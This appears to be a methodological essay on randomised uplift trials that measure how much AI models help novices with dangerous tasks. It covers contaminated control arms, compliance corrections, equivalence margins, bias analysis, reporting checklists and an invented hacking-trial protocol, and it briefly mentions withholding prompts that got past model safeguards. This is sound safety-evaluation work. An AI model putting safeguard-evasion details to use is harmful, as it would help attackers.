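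Monitoring can also miss AI use. Zhang and colleagues used a platform that recorded every request to its models, but they couldn't rule out that control participants used AI elsewhere. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, logged the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They flagged anyone who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answer. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% gave answers consistent with using AI or another outside source.

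Those participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of a control arm improved by that much, its average would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations, and a true uplift of 0.4 would be measured as about 0.26. In simulations, Asher and colleagues found that undetected cheating at this level could shrink measured effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. An uplift trial may be more vulnerable than an ordinary experiment, because cheating makes its control arm resemble its AI arm.

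Some practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they would remove participants who broke the rules. Removing them can make the bias worse. Suppose 20 of 100 control participants turn to AI because they are struggling. Without AI, two of those 20 would have succeeded, as would 18 of the other 80. If AI raises the success rate by 10 points to 30%, keeping the rule-breakers gives a control rate of 22% and a measured uplift of 8 points. Removing them gives a control rate of 22.5% and an uplift of 7.5 points. Researchers should therefore keep everyone in the main analysis and report the results without rule-breakers as a check.

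Practitioners also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users, who were told that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. Nearly a third reported using language models for some of their survey work.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. Only 11% said they had, a much lower figure than the Stanford survey's. They gave other workers a list of statements and asked only how many were true, so that nobody had to admit to a particular one. By comparing lists with and without a statement about using AI, they estimated that 14% had used it. The difference was not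 significant, so the extra privacy did not clearly produce more honest answers. The Stanford survey differed in its questions and participants, so its promise may explain little of its higher figure.

Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users and matched them to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Only 1% of the submissions involved AI, but 68% of the workers had used it at least once. About 63% of survey respondents were weekly ChatGPT users. If those users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of respondents had used AI on a study, nearly four times the share who admitted it when asked directly. This is a rough estimate, since the 408 workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and a few classification errors per person could inflate the 68% figure.

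The 1% figure is probably too low for an uplift trial. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and uplift trials are usually both. Just 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small control arm could have several heavy users or none. Workers also had little to fear from breaking the rules, since researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the chat history showed that the study had prohibited AI.

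How participants are recruited and instructed makes a large difference to how many use AI. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They found none among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use it, although a true rate of up to about 7% could produce that result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's own low estimate is disputed. A political scientist pointed out that the company has a financial stake in the answer and hasn't let outside researchers use its detection tool.

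### Correcting for who used the AI

When some of the AI arm ignore the tool and some of the control arm use it, the intention-to-treat effect is usually smaller than the effect of using AI. Suppose the intention-to-treat effect is 6 points, and 85% of the AI arm used the tool compared with 10% of the control arm. Assignment then changed whether people used AI for 75% of participants:

6 ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 points

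This works because assignment changes AI use for only some participants. Ten per cent would use AI in either arm, 15% would use it in neither, and 75% would use it only if assigned to it. Assignment changes nothing for the first two groups, so the whole 6 points must come from the 75%. Their average gain is therefore 8 points (6 ÷ 0.75). This is called the complier average causal effect, and it needn't apply to anyone else.

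The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The assignment was random.
- Nobody would use AI only if assigned to the control arm.
- One participant's assignment does not affect another's result.
- The records of who used AI are accurate.
- Assignment affects results only by changing whether people use AI. This is called the exclusion restriction.

Open assignment can break the exclusion restriction, because a control participant who is discouraged by their assignment does worse regardless of their AI use. If discouragement accounts for 3 of the 6 points, the effect is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 points, half the original estimate. If rivalry has hidden 3 points, the effect is 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 points. Dividing by 0.75 magnifies any such bias by a third, so the correction cannot substitute for measuring effort.

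The correction also depends on how "use" is defined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of counting people as compliant if they used the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Someone who used it for half of the tasks would count as a non-user despite having benefited from it. If only 50% of the AI arm and none of the control arm passed that threshold, the correction would give 12 points, which is too high. Counting any meaningful use as compliance avoids most of this problem.

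The guidelines recommend reporting the intention-to-treat effect first and the effect corrected for actual AI use as a sensitivity check. In a safety trial, the two should be equally prominent, because an attacker who seeks out an AI system will presumably use it. The confidence interval needs the same correction. At Active Site, 75 of the 77 people in the AI arm used the tools, and four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI, a gap of 92 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference in core-sequence completion ran from −9.9 to 6.9 points. Dividing by 0.92 raises the upper end to 7.5. If 16 control participants had used AI, rather than the four who admitted it, the upper end would be 9.0.

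### "Not significant" and "shown to be small"

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. To show that an effect is small, researchers need to decide how much uplift would matter (the equivalence margin) and then show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. A standard equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie between the negative and positive margins, but only the upper end matters when the concern is misuse.

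The table applies a margin of 5 points to four invented results.

| Measured uplift (95% interval) | Significantly above zero? | Rules out 5 points or more? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (−8 to 12) | No | No |
| 1 point (−2 to 4) | No | Yes |
| 2.5 points (1 to 4) | Yes | Yes |
| 9 points (3 to 15) | Yes | No |

An estimated uplift of 2 points with an interval from −8 to 12 is a weak basis for release, while a statistically significant uplift of 2.5 points could be reassuring. In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues found a difference of −1.4 points in the main outcome. The trial did not rule out a doubling of the control arm's 6.6% success rate, which would add 6.6 points, just inside the interval's upper limit of 6.9.

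The standard formula for the number of people per arm needed to detect a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With these values, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 317 people per arm, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. If costs rose in proportion, the trial would cost about $8 million. Imperfect compliance raises the required number further. If 85% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm use AI, the expected gap falls from 6.6 points to about 5, and the trial needs about 560 people per arm.

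Ruling out a small uplift can take even more people. If 20% of people succeed in both arms, a trial needs about 1,000 per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point uplift. For a task that only 1% of people can do, doubling the success rate adds one point, and ruling that out would take about 1,550 per arm. A laboratory trial can't realistically be that large, so researchers who study very rare successes need other evidence.

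Researchers should base the margin on the decision the trial informs and set it before seeing the results. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a generous margin. Even a narrow interval applies only to the task, people and model in the trial. As one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

### Learning more from a few successes

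Graded measures record how far each participant got, so someone who completes four of five steps contributes more information than someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues tracked individual steps and also set an intermediate milestone for each task. In the RNA task, 18% of the AI arm and 9% of the control arm reached the milestone, while in virus production 13% of both arms did.

Early progress may not lead to more completed attempts. Suppose 60% of the AI arm and 40% of the control arm reach the last step, and only a tenth of those who reach it in each arm complete it. The AI arm's 20-point lead then shrinks to 2 points. Hong and colleagues fitted a model to the steps in which AI multiplies the odds of getting further by the same amount throughout a task. But in cloning, the AI arm led at every step except the last, and a single odds ratio can't describe that reversal. Researchers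 should choose the steps in advance, report each one separately, and give little weight to a participant's own report of having started.

Bayesian pooling estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards their average, most strongly where data are scarce. In Active Site's trial, pooling changed the risk ratio for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The nine completed sequences contributed little information compared with the 95 successes in cell culture, where the AI arm did better. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with these tasks in similar ways. If the AI explains cell culture well but gives bad advice on cloning, the pooled estimate will overstate its help with the whole sequence.

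Bayesian results also depend on the prior, which describes how plausible different effects seemed before the trial. The table combines Active Site's unpooled risk ratio of 0.79 with two invented priors, using a normal approximation on the log scale.

| Prior: central risk ratio (95% range) | Risk ratio after the trial | Probability that AI at least doubles success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.4 to 2.7) | 0.91 (0.43 to 1.95) | 2% |
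| 2 (0.75 to 5.3) | 1.38 (0.65 to 2.95) | 17% |

If a doubling counted as dangerous, a developer using the 9% rule would release the model under the first prior and add safeguards under the second. With so few successes, researchers should report results for several priors, including a pessimistic one.

### Putting a range on each bias

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for chance. Quantitative bias analysis, a method from epidemiology, widens it to include plausible errors in the design. Researchers first choose a range for each bias. Then, thousands of times, they draw a random value from each range, correct the result for those biases, and add random variation to represent chance. They report the range that contains the middle 95% of the corrected results.

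Take a short online trial with 1,000 people per arm, in which 26% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm succeed. The uplift is 6 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 9.7. If the margin is 10 points, the trial seems to support release. Now suppose the researchers consider these ranges plausible:

| Source of bias | Assumed range | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraged control participants | Added 0 to 3 points | Subtract |
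| Rivalrous control participants | Hid 0 to 2 points | Add |
| Unused AI and hidden contamination | AI use differed by 60 to 75 percentage points | Divide by 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Unskilled use | Skilled users would gain 0 to 4 points more | Add |

If every value in each range is equally likely and the biases are independent, the corrected uplift averages about 10 points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 17. About half of the corrected results exceed the margin, so the trial no longer supports release. Most of the change comes from the last two corrections, which are meant to show what a skilled person could do by actually using the tool. A developer interested only in the effect of offering the tool to ordinary volunteers would leave out those two corrections.

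The answer depends on the ranges, which researchers could choose to suit a preferred conclusion if they already knew the result. They should therefore set the ranges before they know the result and explain where each comes from. Logs of active time, attempts and revisions can narrow the range for effort, and device records can narrow the range for contamination. The medical studies of blinding are only a loose guide.

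Researchers can also report how large a bias would have to be to reverse the decision, without having to agree on its likely size. In the online trial, the upper end of the interval is 9.7 points, so it would reach the 10-point margin if rivalry hid 0.3 points of uplift. If the upper end had been 4 points, rivalry would have had to hide 6.

In the Active Site trial, the interval's upper limit of 6.9 points rules out a 10-point uplift if chance is the only source of error. If three of the five control participants who completed the core sequence did so only because of rivalry or hidden AI use, the upper limit would rise to 10.2 points, too high to rule out that uplift.

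## What should the protocol and the report state?

Researchers can fix their margin and their assumptions about bias in a protocol, the plan written before recruitment. A later report describes what they did and found. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include. A companion checklist, SPIRIT, covers protocols.

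There is some evidence that such lists help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of research on 16,604 trials, which found that reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items. Those journals may also have had stricter editors, which could explain some of the difference.

### Rules for treatments that are hard to hide or standardise

Trials of surgery and psychotherapy need extra rules because the results depend on who delivers the treatment and patients often know what they received. *CONSORT Statement for Randomized Trials of Nonpharmacologic Treatments* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2017) sets out those rules, and the 2025 checklist includes several of them. The table shows how each could apply to an uplift trial.

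| What medical researchers should report | Counterpart in an uplift trial |
|---|---|
| The experience of the surgeons or therapists in each arm | Participants' skill at using AI and at searching, and the experience of any tutors |
| How they standardised the treatment or tailored it to individuals | The models, interface and instructions, and whether participants could switch models |
| How they checked that patients and providers followed the protocol | Records of AI use in every arm, including the control arm |
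| Who knew the assignments, including staff who gave other care | Which graders, analysts, session staff and technicians knew the arms |
| What they did to limit bias if blinding was impossible | Staff scripts, separate rooms and measures of effort |
| The delay between randomisation and treatment | The time between learning the assignment and starting the task |

The last rule matters because delays can differ greatly between arms. Boutron and colleagues cite a trial of two treatments for slipped discs in which patients waited an average of three weeks in one group and 13 weeks in the other. In an uplift trial, participants in the AI arm might wait for accounts while control participants start at once, or control participants might use a delay to study.

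Researchers often ignore such rules. A review cited by Boutron and colleagues found that only 6% of surgical trials reported how they had allowed for clustering in their sample size, and 4% in their analysis. *Adherence of trials of operative intervention to the CONSORT statement extension* (Gray, Sullivan and colleagues, 2012) scored surgical reports on a 30-point checklist and found that scores rose by about four points between 2004 and 2010. The gains were in items from the original CONSORT statement, so the rules added by the extension may have changed little by themselves.

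*Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) presents TIDieR, a 12-item checklist for describing the treatment in a study. Researchers state the treatment's name and rationale, the materials and procedures, who provided it, how, where and how much. They also report any tailoring or changes, how they planned to check delivery, and how closely delivery matched the plan. The paper cites a study of 137 non-drug treatments, only 39% of which had an adequate published description, rising to 59% after the original researchers were asked for more information. Materials were missing most often. In an uplift trial, these would include training slides, prompting guides and any hidden instructions to the model.

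Hoffmann and colleagues want the control condition described in as much detail as the treatment, and say "usual care" is not a sufficient description. For an internet-only arm, a report should therefore list the blocked sites, any limits on forums and messaging, and any AI summaries that got past the filters.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT for medical trials of AI. Under these rules, known as CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the AI they used, whether it matches the version in the earlier studies that justified the trial, and whether it changed during the trial. If it changed, they should explain how and why. They should also describe the skill and training users needed, any analysis of the AI's errors, and restrictions on access to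 the system.

Liu and colleagues left out AI systems that keep training on new data, because health care had no real examples at the time. The version rule still covers a chatbot whose provider swaps one model for another, if the provider tells the researchers about the change. But *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 medical AI trials and found that only about 20% stated the version, even though compliance with CONSORT-AI was generally high.

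### The 33 guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Christopher Kelly and colleagues, adapts rules like these to uplift trials. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles:

- **Construct validity:** the outcome measures the ability that researchers care about.
- **Internal validity:** access to AI, and not something else, caused the difference.
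- **External validity:** the researchers state which people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** the data are strong enough to support the claim.
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** other people can check the work and repeat it.

The first four come from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell.

In addition to the blinding precautions described earlier, Kelly and colleagues recommend setting a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70, and checking that grading standards don't drift during marking. They also recommend giving control participants the same screen layout with the AI features disabled, so that the effect of a better interface isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. But a disabled chat window might remind control participants of what they are missing,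 so a plain search page with the same layout seems safer.

The guidelines are weakest on expectancy. None of the 33 is devoted to it, although one recommends addressing novelty, differences in motivation and the effects of being observed. An appendix defines demoralisation and rivalry but offers no remedy. Other guidelines include useful measurements, such as confidence and motivation before randomisation, and active time during the task. The ethics guideline suggests offering control participants AI after the study. To avoid a waiting-list effect, researchers could make this offer only once the trial is over.

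Kelly and colleagues recommend fixed model versions in their discussion of internal validity, but no separate guideline requires them. One guideline calls for checking whether the conclusions hold if the AI system changes during the study. CONSORT-AI gives more precise instructions on what to report about versions. The advice on contamination is more thorough. Researchers should track AI use with activity logs or screen recordings, monitor it during the trial, and decide in advance what level would make them pause recruitment.

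Kelly and colleagues justify their significance threshold of 0.005 by the danger of bad precedents and the many ways researchers can analyse their data. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for very large preregistered trials. In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and dozens of co-authors proposed the same threshold for claims of new discoveries, and Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should justify a threshold for each study.

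Suppose researchers run 100 trials with 290 people per arm. In half the trials, the model has no effect, and in the other half it raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. Tightening the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would prevent about one false alarm but cause the researchers to miss about 15 more models that help. The stricter threshold may suit a scientific claim that AI improves performance, but not a decision about safeguards. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering equivalence tests when effects are small, and these tests suit safeguard decisions better.

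They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and that smaller teams may struggle with the cost.

### What STREAM covers

AI developers usually publish their trials in system cards, not journals. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in those documents, but it was designed for benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues say it explicitly excludes uplift trials, whereas McCaslin and colleagues say only that the criteria are not sufficient for such trials and that some may not apply. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Tom Reed and two co-authors, used STREAM to assess the benchmark evaluations in three developers' reports. These included the report on Claude 4, but the paper did not assess Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning.

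An appendix to STREAM provisionally advises developers running uplift trials to explain how they chose the task and recruited participants, what the sample was too small to show, what AI training participants had, and whether the models had safeguards. Several of STREAM's main criteria would also suit uplift trials. Under these criteria, developers should state which results would change their conclusion, how long they had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

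### A protocol for an invented hacking trial

Suppose a developer wants to know how much an unreleased model, B, would help novice hackers, given that its older model, A, is already public. Researchers randomly assign 900 novices in equal numbers to the internet alone, the internet with A, or the internet with B. Participants have eight hours to break into an isolated practice network and retrieve a flag from its last computer. Participants in the two AI arms use identical chat windows that don't name the model.

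| Decision | What the protocol states |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The effect of assignment to B on retrieving the flag within eight hours, among adults with one programming course and no security experience, compared with A and with the internet alone |
| Control | Supervised internet access on supplied computers, with AI sites and search summaries blocked and no messaging |
| Consent wording | "You will receive one of several sets of resources, chosen at random. Some include AI. We do not know which works best." |
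| Pay | $30 an hour in every arm, plus $50 for each stage completed |
| Training | The same two-hour course on AI and web searching for everyone, before assignment |
| Assessor blinding | Software checks the flags; a referee who cannot see the arm or the chats rules on equipment faults |
| Version rule | Both models, their filters and hidden instructions stay fixed; recruitment pauses if refusals on 50 daily test questions shift by ten or more; newer models wait for the next trial |
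| Dropout rule | Everyone stays in the main analysis, and people who leave count as failures; the report adds bounds if dropout rates differ by more than 5 points |
| Upper limit that triggers action | The developer strengthens B's safeguards if the 95% interval for uplift reaches 10 points over A or 15 points over the internet alone |

The protocol would also list the ranges for any bias analysis.

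Before recruiting, the developer should check how often these limits would trigger action unnecessarily. If 20% of people succeed with the internet alone and 25% with either model, the trial has about an 80% chance of staying below each limit but about a 70% chance of staying below both. Roughly three in ten such trials would lead to stronger safeguards for a model that helps people no more than its predecessor. A developer that finds this rate too high should recruit more people.

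Now suppose the success rates are 20% with the internet alone, 26% with A and 31% with B. The uplift of B over A is 5 points, with an interval from about −2 to 12. This is not statistically significant, but the upper end of the interval is above the 10-point limit, so the developer has to act. The uplift of B over the internet alone is 11 points (4 to 18), which passes the other limit.

### What researchers can keep secret

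Some details of a misuse trial could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the system card. A partly redacted example can still be informative. In one sample question, they omit the pathogen and the laboratory steps but report that the question ranks at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

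In the invented trial, the researchers could withhold the software flaws in the practice network, the participants' commands and any prompts that got past the safeguards. Readers would still need other details, which wouldn't teach anyone to hack: how the researchers assigned people to arms, who knew the assignments, how many people left each arm, what each arm could use, how much participants earned and how the researchers handled rule-breaking.

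Anthropic's 2026 system cards show that developers can publish useful numbers without revealing the task. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported group sizes, time limits and error counts without publishing a working protocol. But it did not report how it assigned participants to groups or whether they knew which model they were using. Readers need this information to judge bias, and security can hardly justify leaving it out. For Claude Mythos 5, readers could at least see that the biology trial had no control arm.

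Chat logs show whether people persisted, ran into refusals or followed bad advice, but they are harder to publish because they may contain dangerous answers. Researchers can instead publish the number of prompts, the number of refusals and the hours of active work for each arm. They can also release a data file with one row per participant, giving the arm, previous experience, stages completed and time of leaving, provided that nobody could identify individuals from it.

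An independent body's statement is useful only if it specifies what the body checked. A good statement would confirm that the assignments match the random list, that the outcome and action limits match the registered protocol, and that the published totals include every randomised participant. The body should also disclose any payment or free model access it received from the developer.

Researchers can register a secret protocol by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. The independent body can later recompute the hash from the full protocol and confirm that it matches. Most of the decisions in the table above could be public from the start, so only the description of the task would need to be registered this way.
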